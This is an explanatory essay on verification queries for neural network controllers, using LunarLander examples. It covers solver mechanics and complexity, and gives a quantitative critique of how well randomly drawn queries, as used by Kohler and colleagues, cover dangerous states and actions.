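# Random Verification Queries for Learned Controllers, and the Problem of Covering Every Risk

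## What is a verification query for a learned controller?

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the state of a system to an action. In reinforcement learning, it is called a policy. Researchers have tried such controllers in aircraft collision avoidance, legged robots and energy systems. The controller's internal numbers come from training rather than an engineer's design, so there are no written rules to read through to check that it never does something dangerous. Engineers can check with a verification query, which is a precise yes-or-no question about the controller that they give to a program called a solver. The solver returns an example or a proof.

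Each query concerns one region of states and one set of actions, so checking a controller takes many queries. No general method exists for writing a list that covers every danger. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, call this an open problem and drew their own queries at random.

LunarLander, a small simulated task that researchers often use to try out learning methods, provides an example. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to come down on a landing pad. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, the state consists of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, the craft's angle, its rate of turning, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. At every step, the controller takes in these numbers and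 outputs one of four actions, which are to do nothing or to fire the left, main, or right engine. A neural network typically does this by computing a score for each action and choosing the action with the highest score. If the body of the craft hits the moon, the episode ends with a penalty of 100 points.

### The question and its possible answers

Write f for the controller. A state box X gives a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. An action set Y holds the actions in question, either as a list or, where actions are continuous quantities such as throttle, as bounds. The query is then:

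Is there a state x in X such that f(x) is in Y?

Kohler and colleagues define their queries this way, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the same condition as its first definition of a violated property. The answer SAT (for "satisfiable") means that such a state exists, and the solver normally returns one, called the witness. UNSAT means that no such state exists in the box.

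Kohler and colleagues give the example of asking whether the controller can push the lander towards the ground when it is close to the ground. Turning this into bounds takes some care, because none of the four actions is simply "push down". The main engine normally lifts the craft, and drives it downwards only when the craft has tipped past the horizontal. A workable query might set the height between 0 and 0.3, the angle between 2 and 4 radians (about 115 to 229 degrees from upright) and both leg contacts to 0. The other four variables can take any value the simulator allows, and the action set contains only the main engine. If the solver returns SAT, the witness is a full list of eight numbers describing a state in which this controller fires the main engine, for example with the craft at height 0.25 and tilted by 149 degrees. If it returns UNSAT, the controller does not fire the main engine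 in any state within these bounds.

Y contains the dangerous actions, so UNSAT is the desired answer. The annual competition for such solvers follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no such counterexample exists. In practice, the solver can also run out of time and leave the query open.

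Queries of this kind are in regular use. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes queries that Veena Krish of Stony Brook University contributed on LunarLander and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Each one checks whether a bounded amount of sensor noise around a specific state can change the command of a controller, and the controllers have between 129 and 512 neurons. The competition's oldest benchmark has 186 queries on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft based on five state variables.

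### How a solver reaches an answer

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

z = −h₁ + h₂ − 1

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in such networks, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are state variables and z is a thrust command, positive towards the ground and negative away from it. The state box is −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, and the action set is z > 0.

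The solver pushes the whole box of states through the network layer by layer, rather than trying states one by one, and tracks how small and how large each quantity can get. In the first neuron, −0.5x₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and 0.5x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so their sum plus 1 lies between −0.5 and 2.5. After the ReLU, h₁ lies in [0, 2.5]. The same arithmetic puts h₂ in [0, 2]. The output z is smallest when h₁ = 2.5 and h₂ = 0, which gives −3.5, and largest when h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, which gives 1, so z lies in [−3.5, 1].

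That range includes positive values, so it doesn't settle the query. But the output can't reach the upper bound of 1, because h₂ equals 2 only when both inputs are at their maximum, while h₁ = 0 requires x₂ to be −1 or less. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). In their toy network, which computes a steering angle that must not exceed 20, plain intervals give a range of [0, 22] when the true range is [6, 16].

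The error shrinks as the box shrinks, so the remedy is to cut the box up and repeat the calculation on each piece. In the example from Wang and colleagues one cut brings the range down to [2, 20], and that is enough for the proof. For the network from Duong and colleagues one cut is enough too, at x₂ = 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] (whole box) | [0, 2.5] | [0, 2] | [−3.5, 1] |
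| [−1, 1] | [−2, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−3, 0] |
| [−1, 1] | [1, 2] | [1, 2.5] | [0, 2] | [−3.5, 0] |

The two pieces cover the whole box, and z cannot rise above 0 in either, so the answer is UNSAT. The bounds are still loose (the true maximum of z is −0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2), but they only need to be tight enough to exclude the action set.

Duong and colleagues' solver instead splits the problem on whether a neuron is on or off. Here, splitting on h₂ completes the proof in two cases. If h₂ is off, then z = −h₁ − 1, which is at most −1. If h₂ is on, then x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, which forces h₁ to be on as well. With both neurons on, the network reduces to the linear formula z = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which never exceeds −0.5 in the box.

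If the action set is instead z < −3, a hard push upwards, the range [−3.5, 1] is again inconclusive. But a solver that evaluates the corner x₁ = −1, x₂ = 2 gets h₁ = 2.5, h₂ = 0 and z = −3.5, so the answer is SAT, with that corner as the witness.

The general procedure is called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes its modern form, in which a verifier splits the box or fixes a neuron, computes bounds for each subproblem, drops the subproblems that the bounds settle, and stops as soon as one yields a counterexample. Current tools replace the constant bounds above with linear functions of the input, which keep some of the dependency between neurons, and they process many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors. Tools of this type did best in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, returned 1,182 SAT and 1,982 UNSAT answers in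 the main track.

An UNSAT answer deserves slightly less trust than a witness. Anyone can check a witness by running the network on it once, and the competition's organisers do so. An UNSAT answer depends on the solver being correct, and solvers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results, or results without a valid witness, for one of the stronger tools, and one for the winner. They name machine-checkable UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal. Many proofs also assume real-number arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers, but the difference matters only for states extremely close to the boundary between two answers.

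### Queries compared with tests

A test runs the controller on one state and checks the action. In the toy network, the states with z < −3 fill one twenty-fourth of the box, so twenty tests at random points would miss all of them and find nothing wrong about 43 percent of the time. More tests lower that chance, but no finite number can check every state in a continuous region. For LunarLander, a grid with a hundred values for each of the six continuous variables already has 10¹² points and still leaves gaps between them. An UNSAT answer to a verification query rules out a violation at every state in the box.

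*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which is a search for one failure. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

A SAT answer shows that the box contains at least one bad state, but not how much of the box the bad states fill. Counting them is a separate and harder problem.

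### What one query costs

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange proved that answering a single query of this kind is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Guy Katz and co-workers had announced the result in 2017, but both halves of their proof had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange repaired.

The first half of the statement is that a SAT answer always has a short certificate, the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can find a witness in polynomial time. Without it, a solver may have to search through the possible on-off patterns, of which there are four for two neurons and about 7 × 10³⁸ for 129. The second half is that no polynomial-time method always finds the right pattern, unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange show this by translating logical puzzles from a family known to be hard into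 networks, so that a fast solver for queries would also solve the puzzles quickly. The problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, later studied the closely related question of whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output. Simple enumeration takes time with the number of inputs in the exponent, and they show that this is essentially the best possible under a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Under that conjecture, extra state variables therefore greatly increase the worst-case running time of any solver. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that the problem remains hard in the worst case even after adding small random noise to every weight, so the hardness doesn't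 depend on finely tuned weights.

The thousands of answers in the competition, each produced within a time limit, suggest that many useful queries are manageable. On standard assumptions, the theory rules out a guarantee that the next query will be manageable too. It doesn't imply that a typical trained controller is hard to verify, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that it is.

### One decision or a whole flight

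Everything so far concerns a single decision. The query includes the controller and a box of states, but not gravity, engine power or the next step. Such a query checks a one-step property. Operators, however, care about closed-loop safety, which means that the controller and the system it steers never reach an unsafe state as they run together over time.

Akinwande and colleagues write the difference out. In their model the next state follows from the current one by

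xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·f(xₜ) + ε)·δ

where F describes how the system moves by itself, B how the controller's action affects it, ε a bounded disturbance and δ the length of a time step. The system avoids danger if, for every permitted starting state and every step up to a horizon T, the state stays out of the unsafe set. (Their full definition of safety also requires the system to reach a goal.)

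The result of the query about the upside-down craft does not settle whether the lander is safe. If the result is UNSAT, the controller may still crash, for instance by doing nothing while the craft falls upright at high speed. If the result is SAT, the controller may still land safely every time because it never lets the craft turn over near the ground. Marzari and colleagues add that small errors, each harmless in its own step, can build up into a violation over a long run.

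Checking the closed loop directly is much harder, because the solver has to handle the physics and one copy of the controller for every time step. Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Eight of the twelve specifications hold, and the tool proved six of those. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 50 steps, none of the six tools they compared reached a conclusion. By contrast, the benchmarks in the competition for single networks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A one-step query leaves out the physics and the passage of time, so for a small controller it takes little enough computation to run hundreds of them.

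## Why did researchers draw queries at random, and what did they find?

Kohler and colleagues drew 500 random queries for each environment (a simulated task such as LunarLander) and ran them on small neural networks. They recorded how long a solver took to answer and used that time as a measure of interpretability, or how easily a person can understand what a controller does. The queries only had to give the solver something to prove, and didn't need to describe real dangers, because the study wasn't testing whether the networks were safe.

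In the wider project, Kohler and colleagues compared the interpretability of different kinds of controllers without asking people to read them. They trained simple controllers to imitate strong ones, a process known as distillation. The simple controllers were linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test combinations of variables, and small neural networks. The team rewrote each one as a plain Python program, then measured how long the program took to compute one action and how many bytes it filled. Trees were more interpretable than networks when judged by computing time, but a network can be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. Kohler and colleagues took a third measure, verification time, from two earlier papers to compare with these two.

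### Interpretability as computational complexity

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) make the theoretical argument in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They look for a mathematical counterpart to the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They propose fixing a question that someone might ask about a model's decision, and calling one class of models more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. More exactly, the question must lie in some complexity class for the first kind of model and be hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second.

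Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. An author whose paper is rejected might hear that it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else mattered. They call this a sufficient reason. To check it, one fixes those two features, lets all the others vary, and determines whether the system rejects every resulting paper.

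This is a verification query in slightly different words. The state box fixes two variables and leaves the rest open, and the action set contains only "accept". UNSAT means the stated reason is sufficient. If the result is SAT, the witness is a long paper in small type that the system accepts.

Barceló and colleagues study this question and three others:

| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
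|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs that fit a partial description does the model accept? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

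A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate, whereas NP requires one for every "yes" answer. This fits the earlier result on ReLU networks, since a witness is a short proof that a reason is not sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that most theorists believe would remain hard even with a solver for NP problems, and #P contains the counting versions of NP problems.

A decision tree is quick to check because each leaf of an ordinary tree covers one box of states and gives one action. To answer a query, a program searches the leaves for one whose box overlaps the state box and whose action is in the action set, so the work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. A ReLU network also divides the states into regions, each with a simple rule, but there can be exponentially many regions and the network doesn't list them.

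This paper's theorems are weaker than the claim Kohler and colleagues cite it for, that the time needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. The theorems concern the worst case for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes-or-no values. Unless P = NP, they rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they do not give an exponential growth rate or show how the time grows for typical trained networks.

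They also compare whole classes of models, so they can't show that a particular tree is easier to interpret than a particular network. The ranking of the classes also depends on the question. In the table, linear models rank ahead of trees for finding a short sufficient reason, but behind them for counting. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

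The table also doesn't separate small networks from large ones, the comparison that Kohler and colleagues made. All the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues do show that the first question in the table is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, under an unproved assumption in complexity theory and for networks whose weights have limited precision. But they have no corresponding result about width, and the networks that Kohler and colleagues compared differ in width.

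### Timing a tree and a network

The other precedent is an experiment in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER, a method that distils a neural network into a decision tree. VIPER gives more weight to the states where a wrong action would do the most harm, which keeps the tree small. On the video game Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the original network did.

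Bastani and colleagues then picked five states at random and computed how far the state variables could move from each before the tree might choose a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For comparison, they trained a separate network and analyzed it at the same five states with Reluplex, the solver that Guy Katz and co-workers presented in 2017. Four of the states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and Reluplex had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's answers were also more precise, to within 0.00001 compared with 0.1 for the network.

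Five states and one network are weak evidence for a general ratio, and solvers have improved a lot since 2018, but the gap is large and agrees with the theory. The paper also compares two trees that play Pong equally well. The one produced by an older distillation method needed 7,967 nodes, and the same computation on it took 36 to 40 seconds per state. It had ten times as many nodes as the other tree and took roughly thirteen times as long, so for trees the time does increase with size.

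Kohler and colleagues describe this comparison as a way to evaluate interpretability. Bastani and colleagues instead wanted controllers that a solver can check, and they distinguished their work from earlier distillation research that focused on interpretability.

Bastani and colleagues also used a carefully designed query for their main safety result. In a simplified Pong, where the player loses if the ball passes the paddle at the bottom, they asked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always comes back up. If it does, the controller never loses. A tree with 31 nodes had scored the maximum in testing, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They added one node to correct the action there, ran the query again, and proved that the repaired controller never loses. Each check took under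 five seconds. The query covers up to 40 steps of play, including the ball's motion, and follows from the rules of the game, whereas a randomly drawn one-step query has no such connection to losing.

### The experiment with random queries

Kohler and colleagues used ReLU networks in four sizes, listed as 2×2, 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16, which most likely means two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons each. They verified the networks with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They left out trees because verifying them takes different software (they name Z3, a general-purpose logic solver), so the times would not be comparable.

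For each query, the researchers drew a state box and an action set uniformly at random. They kept the solving time only if the answer was UNSAT.

Kohler and colleagues plot results for four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. Larger networks took longer to verify. The researchers conclude that verification time falls exponentially as interpretability rises, whether measured by computing time or by program size, and they take this as support for both measures of interpretability.

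The direction of this result is believable, but the exponential form isn't well supported. Four network sizes are too few to tell an exponential curve from a steep polynomial one. The times are also very short, with the axis ending at about 0.3 seconds for HalfCheetah and 1.5 seconds for Walker2d. If the largest network has 32 ReLUs, it has about 4.3 billion on-off patterns, and checking each for a microsecond would take 72 minutes. Marabou evidently needed to check very few of them.

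At this scale, fixed overhead can matter. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* reports that the fastest tool, Marabou, needed 0.2 seconds for a trivially small network. Much of that is start-up time, which Kohler and colleagues may have avoided by keeping the program running between queries. The competition subtracts this overhead and then counts every time below one second as one second, so it would have scored most of the differences in these plots as ties.

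The agreement between the measures is also less informative than it looks. Among networks of the same type, a larger one takes longer to run, takes up more bytes and takes longer to verify, so the three measures were almost bound to agree. Comparing trees with networks would have been a harder test, because running time and size in bytes disagree there. Leaving trees out was reasonable as a matter of measurement, but without them the experiment can't show which of those two measures is right.

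The paper omits several details that a reader would need. Drawing a box "uniformly" could mean drawing two end points for each variable and sorting them, or drawing a centre and a width, and the two rules give boxes of different sizes. The paper also doesn't give the range used for the robots' velocities, which have no fixed limits in the simulator. Kohler and colleagues don't report the share of queries that came back UNSAT, or mention a time limit or any queries that exceeded one.

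The project's public code, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Zoo* (KohlerHECTOR), contains the distilled controllers as Python scripts. Its README has instructions for loading, printing and running a controller in its environment, but nothing about a query generator or Marabou. Unless a script for the experiment is elsewhere in the repository, anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the query distribution.

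### The effect of keeping only UNSAT answers

Kohler and colleagues say they report only UNSAT answers because UNSAT is the desired answer to a query such as whether the lander can push itself towards the ground. That reason applies when the action set contains dangerous actions. Nobody has declared the actions in a random set dangerous, so an UNSAT answer there is neither good nor bad.

A better argument for the filter is that UNSAT times are easier to compare when the aim is to measure how much work a network takes to verify. A solver can stop as soon as it finds a witness, so the time for a SAT answer depends partly on luck. For an UNSAT answer, it has to rule out every part of the box.

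But keeping only UNSAT answers also favours queries with small state boxes and small action sets. If a query with state box X and action set Y is UNSAT, then so is any query with a smaller box inside X and a smaller action set inside Y, because removing states and actions can't create a violation. Enlarging either one can create a violation and turn UNSAT into SAT.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Take a controller with one state variable between 0 and 1 that outputs the state itself as its action. Draw the state box by picking two uniform random numbers and using them as end points, and draw the action set in the same way. The query is UNSAT exactly when the two intervals don't overlap, which happens one time in three. Before filtering, the average interval has width 1/3. Among the UNSAT queries the average is 1/5, and among the discarded SAT queries it is 2/5. So the queries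 that remain are, on average, half as wide as those that the filter throws away. (Kohler and colleagues may have used another rule, but the direction would be the same.)

The filter also favours queries about actions that the controller rarely chooses. If a controller's output always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a query about actions between 0.7 and 0.9 is UNSAT for every state box, however large. Such UNSAT results are more likely in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where each action consists of six numbers. The action set gives an interval for each number, and the query is UNSAT if any number stays outside its interval throughout the box.

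Many of these queries are easy to prove. For the two-neuron network from the previous section, the solver needed a cut to show that z never exceeds 0 on the whole state box. On the small box where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 0.2, the input to the first ReLU lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the input to the second between −1 and −0.6. The first ReLU is therefore always on and the second always off, so the network is a linear formula there. A single pass shows that z lies between −2.1 and −1.9, which completes the proof without a search through on-off patterns, the slow part of verification.

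This probably explains some of the short times. It also means the average describes proofs on fairly easy queries, and proof time might grow faster with network size on large boxes with actions close to those the controller takes. Any query that timed out would also have been left out of the averages, since it has no UNSAT answer, which would lower the averages most for the largest networks. But timeouts were probably rare for networks of this size.

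A more basic problem is that the average time for each network size covers a different set of UNSAT queries. Even if all four sizes received the same 500 queries, a query could be UNSAT for the 2×2 network and SAT for the 16×16 one. Part of the difference in time could therefore come from the queries rather than the networks. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have the same number of state variables (17) and action values (6), and their networks come in the same sizes, but the time axis for Walker2d extends five times as far. Something besides size affects the time, possibly the mix of UNSAT queries.

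The confidence intervals in the plots show only the variation among the queries that remained, which could number 20 or 480, so they don't address this. A simple remedy would be to compare the networks only on queries that are UNSAT for all of them and to report how many there are.

The filter is still fine for a rough check on whether larger networks take longer to verify, but it limits what else one can conclude from the experiment. The UNSAT answers are not evidence that the controllers are safe, and Kohler and colleagues don't present them as such. The experiment also wasn't designed to show what random boxes cover, or what would follow if all of them passed.

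### How solver competitions choose their queries

The queries in Veena Krish's 2022 sensor-noise benchmark also concern single decisions, but each is designed to test whether noise can change the controller's command. The state box is as wide as the noise being considered, and the action set contains every command except the one the controller gives at the centre of the box, so UNSAT means that the noise can't change the command. Besides LunarLander and CartPole, the benchmark includes a task in which one aircraft has to rejoin another in formation. Krish took the networks from research on how noise affects a controller over a whole run, where a program has to answer this one-step question repeatedly.

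AVeriNN, which entered only this benchmark, solved 100 of its queries, 92 of them UNSAT and 8 SAT. The UNSAT answers are favorable but limited, because the query only compares the controller's command with its own command at a nearby state. A controller that consistently gives the wrong command therefore passes.

Other teams in 2022 used randomness, and several tried to control how hard the queries were. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, one team drew random thresholds for a network's output, but first sampled some outputs so that a threshold was about as likely to fall inside the network's range as outside it. Another adjusted the size of the perturbation for each image until simple methods could neither find a counterexample nor prove that none existed. A third discarded images on which a basic verifier succeeded. Kohler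 and colleagues report no such step, and their filter does the opposite, keeping many queries that a basic method could settle.

Removing SAT cases can also make unsound solvers harder to detect. *VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an image-recognition benchmark from a later competition. Its designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound solvers. A solver that answers UNSAT too often would do well on the benchmark, because there are few known counterexamples to prove it wrong.

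The 2022 reinforcement-learning benchmark was not among the scored benchmarks in 2024, but three others still involved controllers. ACAS Xu remained, with its hand-written properties for aircraft turn advisories. LinearizeNN used a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, and verifiers had to determine whether its output stays within a margin of a simpler linear model. LSNC covered controllers for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Its queries concern a Lyapunov function, a quantity that has to keep falling as the craft approaches its target. Brix and colleagues list its networks at only 210 and 406 parameters, with formulas that include sines and cosines as well as ReLUs.

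## Which states and dangers does a uniformly random query cover?

Kohler and colleagues didn't publish their exact rule for drawing boxes, so the calculations below assume a simple one unless they name another. It rescales each state variable to run from 0 to 1, draws two uniform random numbers for it, and uses the smaller as the lower bound and the larger as the upper bound. The first calculations treat all eight of LunarLander's state variables as continuous, although two are yes-or-no leg contacts, which change the figures considerably.

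### How much of the state space do the boxes fill?

The interval between two uniform random numbers is 1/3 wide on average. The draws for different variables are independent, so with d variables a box fills 3⁻ᵈ of the state space on average. For eight variables that is 1/6561, or 0.015 percent. The volumes of 500 such boxes add up to 7.6 percent of the space on average, but some boxes overlap, so together they cover about 6.6 percent on average.

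Most boxes are much smaller than the average one, because a few large boxes account for much of the total volume. The geometric mean, which better represents a typical box, is about 1/163,000 of the space. In HalfCheetah, which has 17 state variables, even the average box fills only one part in 129 million of the space, and 500 boxes cover at most 0.0004 percent.

Coverage is also uneven. A point at position x in a variable's range lies inside the interval when one end falls below x and the other above it. This happens with probability 2x(1 − x), which is 1/2 in the middle of the range, 0.18 a tenth of the way in, and 0 at the edge. The centre of an eight-variable space therefore lies in a given box with probability (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, and all 500 boxes miss it with probability (255/256)⁵⁰⁰, or about 14 percent. For a point a tenth of the way in on every variable, the chance per box is about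 one in 900,000, so 500 boxes almost always miss it.

### What is the chance of meeting a small dangerous region?

A box doesn't have to contain a whole dangerous region to reveal it. An overlap is enough, because the solver checks every state in the box. Suppose that the region runs from a to b on some variable. The random interval misses it if both ends fall below a, which has probability a², or if both fall above b, which has probability (1 − b)². So the interval meets the region with probability

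1 − a² − (1 − b)²

and the chance for the whole box is the product over all the variables.

Take a dangerous cube with sides of length 0.1. If it lies in the middle of the space, from 0.45 to 0.55 on every variable, each factor is 0.595. If it lies in a corner, from 0 to 0.1 on every variable, each factor is 0.19. A variable that the danger doesn't depend on contributes a factor of 1, so the result depends on how many variables the region restricts:

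| Variables restricted to a tenth of their range | Box meets a central region | Box meets a corner region | One random state lands in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 3.6% | 1% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.69% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.00017% | 0.000001% |

Random boxes are far more likely than random points to hit small regions. When all eight variables are restricted, one random box is about 1.6 million times as likely as one random state to hit the central cube, and 170 times as likely to hit the corner cube. A 95 percent chance of hitting the central cube at least once takes about 190 random boxes or 300 million random states.

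The table also shows that a random box is over 9,000 times as likely to meet the central cube as the corner cube, although the cubes are the same size. It takes nearly 1.8 million queries to have a 95 percent chance of meeting the corner cube. With 500 queries, the chance is less than 0.1 percent.

This is a serious weakness, since danger often comes from several variables being extreme together. A lander that is low, falling fast and badly tilted has few ways to recover, while any one of these conditions alone may be harmless. If the danger depends only on those three variables each being in an extreme tenth of its range, 500 boxes have a 97 percent chance of meeting it. With four such variables, the chance falls to 48 percent. Random queries therefore cover dangers reasonably well only when few variables have to be extreme.

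The comparison with random states also changes once it includes computing time. A LunarLander network with two layers of 16 neurons needs about 450 multiplications per state, which take roughly a microsecond. If a query takes a tenth of a second, 100,000 random states can be tested in the same time, and those have a 0.1 percent chance of hitting either cube. For the same computing time, the query is therefore 16 times better than random testing at the centre and almost 600 times worse in the corner. These figures assume that the controller misbehaves throughout the cube. Unlike random tests, the query can also end in a proof.

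### Does a different rule for drawing boxes help?

Some rules fix the width of the box and choose only its position. Here is how three of them compare with the original rule on the eight-variable cubes:

| Rule for each variable | Average share of the space | Meets the central cube | Meets the corner cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random end points | 0.015% | 1.6% | 0.00017% |
| Width 1/3, placed wholly inside the range | 0.015% | 3.2% | 0.000026% |
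| Width 1/3, centred anywhere, cut off at the edges | 0.0076% | 0.12% | 0.0026% |
| Width 0.1, placed wholly inside the range | 0.000001% | 0.00059% | 0.0000023% |

Fixing the width at 1/3 keeps the average volume the same but makes the neglect of corners worse, because a box that has to fit inside the range rarely reaches its edge. Letting the centre fall anywhere and cutting off whatever sticks out makes the corner cube 15 times as likely to come up as under the original rule, but the central cube 13 times less likely. That trade is probably worthwhile for anyone worried about extreme combinations, although the corner cube's chance is still only 0.0026 percent.

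Narrow boxes do poorly everywhere. They suit other uses, such as the sensor-noise queries in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, where each box surrounds one specific state. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) object to relying on such point properties for learned controllers, because each one gives assurance only around a single point and experts must choose which points to check.

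### How do the figures change for the real LunarLander?

The two leg contacts are always exactly 0 or 1, but an interval between two continuous random numbers, such as 0.2 to 0.7, contains neither value. If a program draws all eight intervals this way, almost none of its boxes contain a state that the simulator can produce, and the answers are about a craft whose legs are partly touching the ground. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), which verifies a LunarLander controller with a memory, avoids this by treating the contacts as Boolean variables.

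A natural repair is to draw both ends of each leg interval from the values 0 and 1. The box fixes the leg at 0 a quarter of the time, fixes it at 1 a quarter of the time, and otherwise allows both, so it allows each leg value with probability 3/4. With six continuous variables and two legs, the average box covers 1/1296 of the space, counting the four leg combinations equally. On average, 500 boxes cover about 25 percent, up from 6.6 percent. For a given leg combination, the chance of meeting a central cube rises to 2.5 percent and the chance of meeting a corner cube to 0.0026 percent.

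The ranges of the other variables also matter, because the rule rescales whatever range the simulator declares, and the middle of that range need not be the middle of the physically possible values. According to Gymnasium, the horizontal and vertical positions run from −2.5 to 2.5, with the landing pad at zero. Ground level is therefore near the centre of the declared vertical range, where random boxes are most common.

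This helps with the query about the upside-down craft near the ground. A random interval meets the query's height condition 56 percent of the time and its angle condition 53 percent of the time, and the two legs contribute a factor of 9/16, so about 17 percent of random boxes overlap the query's region. But an overlap reveals a danger only if it includes states in which the controller fires the main engine, and those might fill a small part of the region.

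Changing the declared ranges also changes the test. Version 3 of LunarLander widened the position limits from 1.5 to 2.5 in each direction and doubled the limits on velocity and angle. If the doubling includes the rate of turning, the declared space became 44 times as large. Researchers who publish a query distribution therefore need to state the ranges they used, or a later researcher who follows the same rule will draw different boxes.

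### What if the dangerous action is not in the action set?

A query whose box overlaps a dangerous region cannot detect the danger if its action set leaves out the dangerous action. LunarLander has four actions, so there are 15 non-empty action sets, and any given action belongs to 8 of them. If the program draws each set with equal probability, the set includes the dangerous action just over half the time. One of the 15 sets contains all four actions, and a query with that set returns SAT for any controller.

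Continuous actions reduce the odds much further. In HalfCheetah, all six numbers of an action have to fall in their intervals. Suppose the danger is one joint command at 95 percent of its range. A random interval contains that value with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The other five commands may be irrelevant to the danger, but they also have to fall in their intervals, and each does so at most half the time. The action set therefore contains the dangerous action in at most 0.3 percent of queries. With 17 state variables, a random box overlaps a central cube of side 0.1 only 0.015 percent of the time, so both happen in at most about one query in 2.3 million.

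Extreme actions have the same problem as extreme states. If a controller outputs exactly its maximum command, an interval with random end points almost never contains that value. A better random generator would leave irrelevant commands unrestricted and sometimes extend an interval to the limit, but someone has to know which commands are irrelevant.

### What do SAT and UNSAT mean when nobody chose the actions?

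In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must not drive forward. When a query checks for that violation, a SAT answer reveals a fault and an UNSAT answer rules it out. A randomly chosen set of actions isn't tied to a danger in this way, so a SAT answer need not reveal a fault.

Suppose a box contains states in which the lander is upright and high above the pad, and the action set contains only "do nothing". The query will probably return SAT, with a witness in which the lander is correctly drifting down with its engines off. The box could still contain another state in which doing nothing is disastrous. To find out, someone would have to exclude the harmless states and run the query again.

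UNSAT is just as hard to interpret. It may prove that the controller never fires the left engine in a region where firing it wouldn't be dangerous. It can even expose dangerous behaviour. If the box contains states in which the craft is falling fast towards the ground, and the action set contains only the main engine, UNSAT proves that the controller never brakes in those states.

An engineer could label each random query afterwards by deciding whether its actions are dangerous, harmless or necessary in its box. This may be feasible for small boxes, but a large box usually contains states of all three kinds, so no single label fits. Zangooei and colleagues point out the more general obstacle that reinforcement learning has no predefined correct action for each state, and the best action is unknown before training.

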